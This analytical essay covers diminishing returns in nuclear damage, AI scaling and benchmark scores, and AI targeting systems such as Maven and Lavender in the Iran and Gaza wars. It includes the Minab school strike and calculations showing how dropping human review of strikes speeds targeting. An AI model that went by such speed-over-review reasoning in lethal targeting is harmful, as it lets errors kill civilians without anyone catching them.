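Adding up destroyed factories understates the economic damage, because the surviving factories need power, parts and fuel that the destroyed ones supplied. Nick Ritchie, who teaches international security at the University of York, extends this reasoning to the world economy in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (October 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit. He argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could push up food prices, bring down water and power systems, and overwhelm governments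 far from any explosion. The argument is plausible, but it does not include a number that an analyst could plot.

Smoke could matter more than either. If city fires are hot enough, they lift soot into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out and it can block sunlight for years. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a notice for a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, gives his rough estimate that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that crop failure and social breakdown could kill ten times as many. Toon adds that the second figure is hard to predict.

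The National Academies committee was more cautious. It proposed four wars for future researchers to model, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, but did no modeling itself and did not estimate their results. Congress had also excluded fallout from its task. The committee stressed that each step, from ignition to soot to climate to harvests, adds uncertainty. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided.

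According to the committee, once the smoke is thick enough, more of it may cause little further dimming. Climate damage may therefore level off too. Nobody knows how many warheads that would take, and the number may depend heavily on where they explode. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports climate modeling by Zhihong Zhuo's team at the University of Quebec in Montreal, in which a relatively small war between India and Pakistan does as much damage to the ozone layer as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

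If a Soviet first strike set enough American cities on fire, the smoke would also spread to the Soviet Union and might ruin its harvests, even if the United States never fired back. That would make a first strike less attractive, but only to leaders who believed the forecast.

### Whether the flat survives

Suppose each warhead in the toy country used to calculate the city curve kills everyone in the city it hits, instead of half of them. The number of warheads needed to kill 28.5 million people then falls from 255 to 64, and the number needed to kill 32.6 million falls from 511 to 128. The attacker needs a quarter as many warheads at both points, and each doubling of the number of warheads still adds about 4 million deaths. More lethal warheads shift a logarithmic curve to the left without changing its shape, so they cannot create a knee. McNamara's shelters had the same effect in the other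 direction, by a factor of about 1.7.

Real countries have a limited number of cities, so fire does change the shape of the curve. It lets the attacker destroy the large cities with fewer warheads and move on to small towns, where most of the area that burns is fields. McKinzie and colleagues' figures show the effect, though they used different targeting rules for the two attacks. Fifty-one warheads threaten 38 million Russians, and 192 kill 54 million, so nearly four times as many warheads raise the number by about 40 percent.

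The industrial curve still flattens under all these assumptions, because shelters and evacuation do not protect factories, and fire would mean a smaller attack could destroy them. The population curve is sure to flatten only if people stay in the cities. The attack size at which a planner might stop varies much more. Killing a quarter of the population takes 31 equivalent megatons if Russian cities burn and 525 if everyone in the Soviet Union has shelter, and an evacuation could raise the figure further.

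## Whether AI capability levels off as computing grows

McNamara's staff could draw the destruction curve because a warhead of known yield kills a roughly predictable number of people. Artificial intelligence has no comparable unit. A country buys computing power, a developer uses it to train a model whose skill is measured, and the armed forces may or may not turn that skill into destroyed targets. Returns could diminish at either step. Even a much better model adds little if the army has run out of missiles, but a small improvement could matter a great deal if it led to finding a hidden submarine. Researchers have better data on the step from computing to skill, and a formula for part of it.

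### What ten times the computing buys

Developers start training a language model by having it predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Its error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, averaged over many words. A model with a loss of 2.0 typically gives the right word a probability of e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.

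The loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace these "scaling laws" for language to papers published in 2020 and 2022, and list similar ones for protein structures, sound and recommendation systems. The usual form is

L = a + b × C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is the computing used in training. The constant a is the loss that no amount of computing removes, b sets the size of the rest, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks. The constants below are illustrative: a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and α = 0.1, with C = 1 for the starting model.

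| Training computing | Removable loss | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 13.5% |
| 10 | 0.397 | 1.897 | 15.0% |
| 100 | 0.315 | 1.815 | 16.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.251 | 1.751 | 17.4% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.500 | 22.3% |

Ten times the computing removes about 21 percent of the removable loss, and halving that loss takes 1,024 times the computing. Each successive tenfold increase also reduces the loss by less, first by 0.103, then by 0.082, then by 0.065. These returns are worse than logarithmic, and the total reduction has a ceiling. Judged by the loss alone, AI looks rather like the Soviet industrial curve.

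A low loss matters because of what it lets a model do. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, measured by metrics such as the loss, from its capabilities, the real-world problems it can solve. Performance improves continuously, while capabilities such as adding three-digit numbers can appear suddenly.

On long tasks, a small drop in the error rate can make a large difference. Suppose a job has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the model makes a mistake on 2 percent of steps. The model finishes 13 percent of such jobs. If ten times the computing cuts its mistakes by the same 21 percent as above, it finishes 20 percent. The next two tenfold increases bring it to 28 and then 37 percent. Each increase removes fewer mistakes than the last but adds more finished jobs. The gains start to shrink soon afterwards, since no model can finish more than 100 percent of its jobs. On a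 job of 1,000 steps, the gains would still be growing at that point.

### Three places to spend computing

The formula describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems that a program can check and the developer adjusts it toward whatever worked. This stage needs few new books or web pages, but it needs many problems with reliable checks, which are easier to find in mathematics and programming than in most other work.

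A third way to use more computing is to let the model work through a problem at length before it answers. Developers pay for training once and every later user benefits, but someone has to pay for this computing again with each question. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports the cost for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The model came first in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, averaging 45 minutes and $26.54 per task.

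The simplest way to use more computing when a model answers is to let it try several times and keep an attempt that passes a check. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds follows the same formula as the chance that at least one of several warheads destroys a silo. When each attempt has a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one success is 65 percent after ten attempts and 96 percent after thirty, so further attempts at that problem add very little. The first attempts at a new problem add much more, as do the first warheads aimed at a new silo.

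Repeated attempts don't help with a problem the model cannot solve at all, and they help less when it keeps making the same mistake. They are useful only if someone can recognize the right answer.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose *International AI Safety Report* draws on experts from more than 30 countries, found that recent progress came increasingly from work done after pretraining, though larger pretraining runs still helped. Extra computing at answering time had brought especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. A better-trained model can even need less computing at answering time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes.

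### Why every percentage score flattens

Most tests of AI, known as benchmarks, give a score from 0 to 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* models such scores with a formula from educational testing. (Epoch AI is a research group that measures AI progress.) If A is a model's ability, D the difficulty of the test and s its slope, the expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−s × (A − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, which has models write machine-learning programs for unusual data, has a slope of 0.08. Epoch AI calculated the first two rows below, and the others use the same formula.

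| Ability | Score on ARC-AGI | Score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 160 | 96% | 76% |
| 170 | 99.4% | 88% |
| 180 | 99.9% | 94% |

Ability rises by 10 from each row to the next, but the ARC-AGI score rises by 47 points at the first step and by only half a point at the last. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that AI had reached the flat of the curve.

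GPT-6 Astra has scored at or near the maximum on several tests. It scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI described these results as the limit of what the tests can measure. A test is a finite target set because it has a fixed number of questions and a model gets credit for each only once.

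### Joining the tests together

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this flattening by combining many tests into one scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of tests at 41. Many models have taken several of them, so a statistical program can estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, even though the models took different tests. When the best models all pass a test, it no longer separates them, and harder tests do so instead.

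Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting one 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum score. It has gone on rising while individual tests filled up:

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

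The last figure was a record when Epoch AI published it in its newsletter of November 11, 2026. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch AI had calculated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since o1-mini, one of the first "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Among earlier models the rate was 6 points a year. Extending the September trend gave a prediction of 168 for mid-November, with a 90 percent range of 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2's score was at the top of that range, about five months ahead of the trend. Part of the gap may come from a change Epoch AI made to its statistical method on November 4.

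The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index started in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 when it had a lot of time to answer.

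The score thus rose by about 1.5 points a month up to July and by about 6 points a month after that. The difference exaggerates the speed-up, because a percentage score changes fastest near the middle of its range. The odds of success, which make a fairer comparison, grew by about 25 percent a month in the first period and 38 percent a month in the second. The Remote Labor Index has a ceiling too, and its monthly gains will have to shrink as it approaches 100 percent, however fast the models improve.

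### What the scales do not measure

The size of a point on the Epoch index depends on the formula, so a straight line on the index does not prove that returns are constant. If Epoch AI had replaced every ability A with exp(A) and adjusted the formula to match, the predicted test scores would be exactly the same, but the trend would curve sharply upward. Epoch AI notes that an index value means nothing by itself, and that when the index began, a gain of 5 points went with a doubling of the METR time horizon. METR is an independent group that evaluates AI models, and its time horizon measures how long a task AI can complete. If that relationship still holds, a steady gain of 14 points a year means that the length of these tasks grows about sevenfold a year.

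The index also doesn't measure some of what an employer would want. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index. Epoch AI also warns that developers can train their models to do well on particular tests, which makes some models look more capable than they are.

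For military purposes, the largest omission from both indices is an enemy who interferes with the work, for example by hiding the freelance client's files or jamming the test. Neither index measures how many targets a model would help to destroy, and no conversion rate exists between index points and targets.

### Data, electricity and money

Bengio and colleagues thought AI progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or speed up sharply if AI began to accelerate its own development. They thought existing trends were consistent with continued improvement.

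The data limit has already been partly tested. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that training could use up the supply of high-quality text by 2026. That year is nearly over, and the index has risen faster than before. The estimate may still have been right about text. Developers moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning and to computing at answering time, which depend less on new writing, and better algorithms get more out of the same data. Outsiders can hardly tell how far pretraining has slowed, because the leading companies publish little about how they train their models.

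Electricity could become a limit later, since power plants and grid connections take years to build. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of computing, power and data to 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck through that year. Chip makers are also getting more useful work out of their hardware. By an estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

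Money is the firmest limit on the growth of computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. At that rate it would reach $640 billion a year in late 2028 and $10 trillion in late 2030, about a third of the current output of the American economy. So spending growth has to slow within a few years, and the effect on capability will depend on how much of the progress came from spending.

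Quadrupling is two doublings, so a developer with Anthropic's budget that kept pace with the index would gain about 7 points for each doubling of its spending. That figure overstates the effect of spending, because chips and algorithms were improving at the same time. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If those rates applied to today's language models, the developer's effective computing would grow 14-fold each year, and each doubling of it would add a little under 4 points.

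On the first reading, progress would stop when spending stopped growing. On the second, it would continue at nearly 7 points a year, about the pace of 2023 and 2024. The second is probably closer to the truth because chips and algorithms clearly improve, but the exact rates are guesswork, and finding better algorithms also takes computing. On either reading, a buyer who spent less would slow progress even if the curve had not reached a ceiling.

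### What no computer can predict

The constant a in the scaling law is a lower limit on loss that no amount of spending can reduce. A model that predicts tosses of a fair coin cannot get its loss below 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Ordinary text also contains a good deal of randomness, and so does war, where an enemy commander may not yet have decided what to do.

Some tasks also reach a practical ceiling long before randomness limits performance. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so later advances in AI have added almost nothing to that task. Pilz and colleagues cite a voice-controlled device that responds to a fixed list of commands and gains nothing from understanding rarer words. They report that researchers had seen a model learn everything it could from its training data only in a toy experiment, and that those researchers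 thought most applications were still far from that point.

These ceilings apply to one task at a time. The question for AI in general is whether the supply of harder tasks is running out, and the evidence from 2026 suggests it is not. After GPT-6 Astra had filled up several of the hardest tests, Fable 5.2 still scored higher on the index and roughly doubled Astra's score on the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic also reports that it solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, which no test contained. More capable models are on the way. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that an unreleased Anthropic model scores 186.3 on the company's own version of the index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. (A reference page titled *Epoch AI* explains that the company's version relies mostly on internal tests, so its scores do not compare directly with Epoch AI's.)

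### Doublings and cities

Among McNamara's figures, the population curve matches this pattern most closely. Each doubling of the attack adds roughly the same number of deaths, just as each doubling of money or effective computing adds roughly the same number of points to the index.

The similarity is limited because McNamara's staff knew roughly from the census where the towns would run out, while the index draws on a list of tests that people can lengthen whenever they like. The index therefore has no maximum by design, which is not evidence of whether ability has one.

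The index can also fail if models improve faster than people can write harder tests. Epoch AI scores a model only if it gets between 10 and 90 percent on at least four tests, so the index would have trouble measuring the best models just when their progress was fastest. If capability reached a real ceiling, the best models would keep scoring badly on new tests, and ten times the computing would not raise their scores. That has not happened on any broad scale so far.

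An air force has a finite list of targets, such as bridges, radars and missile launchers. Once a model can find all of them, scoring another 14 points on tests doesn't make it any more useful for that task.

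## What limits the value of better AI in an air campaign

Before an air force can destroy a missile launcher, someone has to spot it, recognize it, approve the attack, choose and deliver a weapon, and check whether it worked. Armed forces call this sequence the kill chain. AI already does part of the work at most of these steps, and a better model would do more of it, but it could not shorten a two-hour flight to the target.

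### From the first image to the damage report

The main American system for this work is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a program that began in 2017 and first helped analysts get through drone video. Most of what follows about the software comes from CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington.)

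When a drone flies over a launcher, its camera records the launcher along with thousands of other things. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Software that discards the empty pictures is therefore very useful.

Computer-vision models then draw a yellow box around the launcher on an analyst's screen. The analyst confirms or rejects the label after comparing it with other evidence, such as radar or intercepted signals. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources feeding into Maven. Language models, added later, let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and search thousands of detections for patterns. Anthropic's Claude did this in early 2026, but Defense One's *What the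 Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls it an add-on because Maven could already combine data and assess damage without it.

The strike then needs approval. A lawyer tells the commander what the strike might do to people nearby, and planners check the site against a list of places they must not hit, such as schools. The software displays the evidence and passes the request up the chain of command. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot, DefenseScoop reported.

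To assign a weapon, Maven ranks the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to the target, and the user picks one and sends the order. American staffs usually match a weapon to the target before they consult the lawyer, because the harm to bystanders depends on the weapon. Once the order is sent, the aircraft still has to fly to the target, and AI contributes little to the attack unless the weapon can steer itself in the last part of its flight.

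Finally, analysts study new images to see whether the launcher is wrecked. Models can compare the images, but only after a drone or satellite passes over again. If the launcher survived, the cycle starts over.

### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose this cycle takes ten hours. Finding the launcher, confirming what it is and preparing the request take six of them. The commander's review takes one hour, the flight two, and the wait for new images one. If AI does the first six hours of work ten times faster, that work takes 36 minutes, but the other four hours don't change. The whole cycle then takes 4.6 hours, about 2.2 times faster than before.

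Programmers know the general formula as Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster it makes that share. With f = 0.6:

| AI's speedup of its own steps | Speedup of the whole cycle |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.46 times |
| Unlimited | 2.5 times |

This curve has an upper limit. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speedup would be a major technical achievement, but it would save only 32 minutes.

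The formula gives the time for one target. A campaign works on many targets at once, so the number it can strike in a day depends on the step with the smallest capacity:

strikes per day = the smallest of (targets identified, targets approved, weapons delivered)

If analysts identify 1,000 targets a day, commanders approve 600 and aircraft can deliver weapons against 400, the air force strikes 400. An AI that identified 10,000 a day would not change that number.

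American planners take 72 hours to prepare each day's flights, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that has studied how AI might shorten the process. These cycles overlap, with a new one starting every day, so halving the 72 hours would not increase the number of bombs dropped daily, though it would help against launchers that move within a day.

### The Army's figures for Maven

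The best-known evidence for Maven comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff, a hundredfold saving in labor. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the work, gave a much smaller figure, saying that the system let a staff plan an operation the size of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people (Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, relaying The Economist). Both may be right, since planning a whole war involves much more than choosing targets.

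Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If AI made the collecting instantaneous, they could work at most about 33 times faster. A hundredfold gain would require faster analysis too.

These figures measure staff and hours, not damage to an enemy. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, which do not hide or shoot back. The figures are also weak evidence of accuracy. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the corps's analysts. US officials told Bloomberg that Maven's rate could fall below 30 percent in deserts where the weather changes the landscape abruptly, according to *We want to use it for everything*, a magazine article reposted by Newswav. The models have probably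 improved since, but the Pentagon has not published newer figures.

Army leaders hope that Maven will let them make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to dismiss. If 20 people shared this work, with one person making each decision, they would have 72 seconds per decision. By 2025 the head of the agency that ran Project Maven said that Maven could already make 1,000 recommendations an hour. That comes to 24,000 a day, far more than any air force can strike.

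### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, says Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper makes a more modest comparison in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), describing the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening of the 2003 war. An opening attack is a poor test of speed, because planners have weeks to prepare it and the number of strikes depends heavily on how many ships and aircraft are in place.

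The pace afterwards is more informative. Bloomberg gives the first two totals below, and CSET cites a briefing by Cooper for the third. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the 13,000 as the total after one month, while Medill, a news service at Northwestern University, gives more than 13,000 for the whole campaign of about six weeks.

| Date | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the row above |
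|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours | 1,000 | – |
| March 5 | 2,000 | about 250 |
| March 11 | 5,500 | about 580 |
| Late March or early April | 13,000 | about 280 to 400 |

Al-Monitor (2026) cites a similar CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Maven could apparently recommend at least fifty times as many, so by then something else was limiting the pace of strikes, either the supply of aircraft and weapons or the supply of targets worth striking.

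President Trump thought the limit was the number of targets. On March 11 he told Axios (2026) that there was "practically nothing left" to hit. More than half of the targets in the final count came after that remark, so either he was wrong or the list was still growing.

The list did run low in July, when American forces spent two weeks bombing the coast around the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), citing Axios, reports that Cooper advised stopping because his forces had hit most of the campaign's targets. The alternative was to return to full-scale war and attack the 20 percent left on the original list. If the 13,000 were the other 80 percent, that list held about 16,000 targets, of which some 3,000 were left.

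Weapons were running low at the same time. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimates that the war used about half of the American stock of three missile types, including the Patriot and THAAD interceptors, and about a third of several others, including the Tomahawk cruise missile. Enough remained for any likely course of the war with Iran, but not for a comfortable margin in a war with China. The most urgent shortage was of interceptors, which protect American bases and allies from Iranian missiles. Better target-finding would save interceptors only if it helped destroy Iranian launchers before they fired.

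Iran could still fight after Cooper's halt. Cooper told Congress that his forces had achieved their military objectives in under 40 days, and he disputed reports that American intelligence thought Iran had kept most of its prewar missile capacity. But O'Connor reports that Iran was still striking American forces and tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat who studies technology and war, told him that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory.

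### A school on the target list

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawks hit a primary school and the ground beside it in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but reporters have pieced together much of what happened.

The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which Калинин (2026) summarizes in Russian in *Провал разведки и технологий*. Military intelligence had listed the site for years as belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images had shown for nearly ten years that walls and new entrances separated the school from the base next door. An analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir answered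 that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relies on former officials who reject the idea that AI was at fault. Defense One argues instead that Maven let planners choose targets faster than people could check them. The evidence is consistent with both views. A wrong database entry could have led to the same strike in 2003, and the 1991 and 2003 wars also had mistaken strikes. But staff who trust the software to find errors stop looking for them, and a faster targeting cycle gives them less time to look.

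Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had also cut its teams that work on preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No one from these teams checked the site in Minab.

Checking the targets would have taken relatively few people. If two analysts each spent an hour on every one of 13,000 targets, the work would total 26,000 hours. At ten hours a day over the 39 days of the main campaign, that is 67 analysts. Central Command had more than 50,000 service members in the region. Review is a serious bottleneck for a launcher that will drive away in twenty minutes, but not for a building that will still be there an hour later.

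Nobody outside the Pentagon knows the error rate for the whole campaign. One confirmed disaster among 13,000 targets establishes only a minimum rate, and even a rate of 1 percent would mean 130 wrong targets. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces cannot know whether their AI tools make things better or worse unless they assess the effects of their strikes.

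### Gaza and the lengthening list

Israel had run short of targets before it used AI to find them. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 war, he said, a machine produced 100 a day, and Israeli forces struck about half of them.

In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, the target list grew to include people. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported in April 2024, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said commanders approved the system's use after a check of a few hundred names found about 10 percent to be wrong. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using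 AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, the system wrongly marked 3,700 people, 10 percent of the 37,000 on its list. At 20 seconds each, reviewing the whole list takes about 206 hours, or five weeks of work for one person. At an hour each, 100 officers working ten hours a day would need a little over five weeks.

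The campaign ran short of targets, and the standard for choosing them then fell. Officers told +972 that superiors pressed them for more names, and that on days with too few they lowered the score a person needed to count as a target. The people who set this threshold can always lengthen the list, but the names they add each time are less likely to be correct. Precise weapons were also scarce, so the officers said they saved them by using unguided bombs against junior militants, which puts more civilians at risk.

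The same thing happens to a detector as an enemy loses its launchers. Suppose a country has 100,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are launchers. The detector recognizes 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles.

| Launchers left | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Share wrong with a detector that errs a tenth as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
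| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 52% | 10% |
| 500 | 450 | 990 | 69% | 18% |
| 100 | 90 | 990 | 92% | 52% |

The detector is as accurate as before, but fewer launchers remain among the trucks, so a larger share of its flags are wrong. This is one case where better AI becomes more valuable as the campaign goes on. A commander who will accept no more than one wrong flag in five can never use the first detector, but can use the second until about half of the launchers are gone.

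### Buildings and launchers

Airfields, headquarters and power stations form a finite target set, at least during a short war. An air force that can strike 400 targets a day finishes a list of 2,000 in five days. Better AI might cut that to three, which could matter a great deal if the enemy uses those targets to fight back. After that, nothing is left on the list unless the enemy repairs some of the targets.

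Fighters and launchers are different because the enemy replaces them. Suppose the enemy puts r launchers into service each day, by building them, repairing them or bringing them out of tunnels, and the attacker destroys a share h of those in service each day. The number in service settles where the losses equal the additions, at r/h. For r = 10:

| Share destroyed each day | Launchers in service | Launchers destroyed each day |
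|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |

Better AI raises the share of launchers destroyed, and each doubling of that share halves the number the enemy can use. This gain lasts only while the strikes continue. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that American officials value Maven because quick reselection of targets keeps Iran from rebuilding what it has lost. Against nuclear missiles, even the last row would be a failure, since 20 survivors could destroy 20 cities. The number destroyed per day is the same in every row, so a commander who counts wrecked launchers cannot tell a good detection system from a poor one.

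The same pattern appears in Ukraine on a much larger scale. Small drones that a pilot steers through a video link now cause most of the casualties on both sides. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated that these drones hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time, and 70 to 80 percent of the time with software that takes over for the final approach, when jamming often cuts the link. At those rates, the software lets a unit use fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten, which has about the same effect as a fivefold increase in drone production.

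Artillery shells were scarce in Ukraine, particularly in early 2024, as were trained pilots and working radio links, but targets never were. AI helped with the links, although both sides also got around jamming by trailing a fiber-optic cable behind the drone, which requires no AI. By Ukrainian estimates, Russia lost around 30,000 soldiers a month in 2025 and recruited about as many. Much like the launchers in the table, Russia's army therefore stayed roughly the same size while Ukraine's drones improved.

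There is no published figure for how often the guidance software locks onto the wrong thing, but people who make such weapons know the risk. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the Minab strike exposed a known danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

### Lifting the limit

The ten-hour cycle shows what an air force gains by changing something other than its AI. The first row below already includes the tenfold speedup.

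| Change | Cycle time | Speedup over the original |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6 hours | 2.2 times |
| AI, no commander's review | 3.6 hours | 2.8 times |
| AI, drones already overhead (15-minute flight) | 2.85 hours | 3.5 times |
| AI, drones overhead and no review | 1.85 hours | 5.4 times |

Keeping armed drones overhead saves more time than removing the review, and it leaves a person in charge. Also removing the review makes the cycle about 1.5 times as fast, but it allows errors that nobody catches before the weapon lands. The split of hours is invented, and a military whose commanders took four hours to decide would be more tempted to remove the review.

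More munitions allow more strikes, but producing them is slow. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* describes replacing the missiles used in the Iran war as taking several years. Cheap drones are faster to produce. A Tomahawk costs around two million dollars, and a small Ukrainian attack drone costs several hundred. But the small drone carries a few pounds of explosive and usually flies less than 15 miles, so thousands of them could wreck trucks near the front but could not reach a bunker in central Iran. Longer-range drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each and carry a much smaller warhead than a Tomahawk does.

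Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that limits of this general kind will persist, because AI changes the world only as fast as people and organizations can adapt to it. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. On this view, a more capable model does little until the institution using it adapts. Narayanan and Kapoor expressly left military AI out of their analysis, so applying their argument to air campaigns goes further than they did.

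CSET found that the main obstacle to using AI in air planning and ammunition supply was access to data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. The 2019 note about the school in Minab was also inaccessible. A better model could probably have read the note and flagged the school if someone had connected the system holding the note to the one the model used.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, made the opposing case in a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay on what he calls precise mass, the use of cheap guidance and autonomy to field accurate weapons in very large numbers. In the extreme case, drones would find, choose and attack targets without a pilot or a reviewer. The number of strikes would then depend on how many drones the factories made, and every improvement in the software would make each drone more useful.

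Institutions can also move quickly when they want to. Palantir says the number of Maven users doubled every six months for more than two years, and CSIS infers a total of about 80,000 by 2026. Ukraine rebuilt much of its army around drones in about three years because it was losing ground and short of shells. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument looks stronger for a large peacetime bureaucracy than for a country fighting for survival.

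Large numbers of autonomous weapons would probably remove the limits set by the supply of pilots and weapons and by the need for approval, at least in strikes on vehicles and troops. They would not increase the number of buildings worth striking, and the enemy can build drones too. Cheap Iranian drones and missiles helped deplete the American stock of interceptors, each of which costs far more than the weapon it shoots down.

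A higher rate of destruction also does not always bring the result the attacker wants. When the bombing paused in July, Cooper judged that it had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, yet the Strait of Hormuz was still closed, according to The Week's *Trump pauses Iran strikes amid missile shortage fears*. A shipowner deciding whether to send a tanker through cares about the launchers that are left, and Iran can keep most ships away by hitting one occasionally.

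## Whether software vulnerabilities are a finite target set

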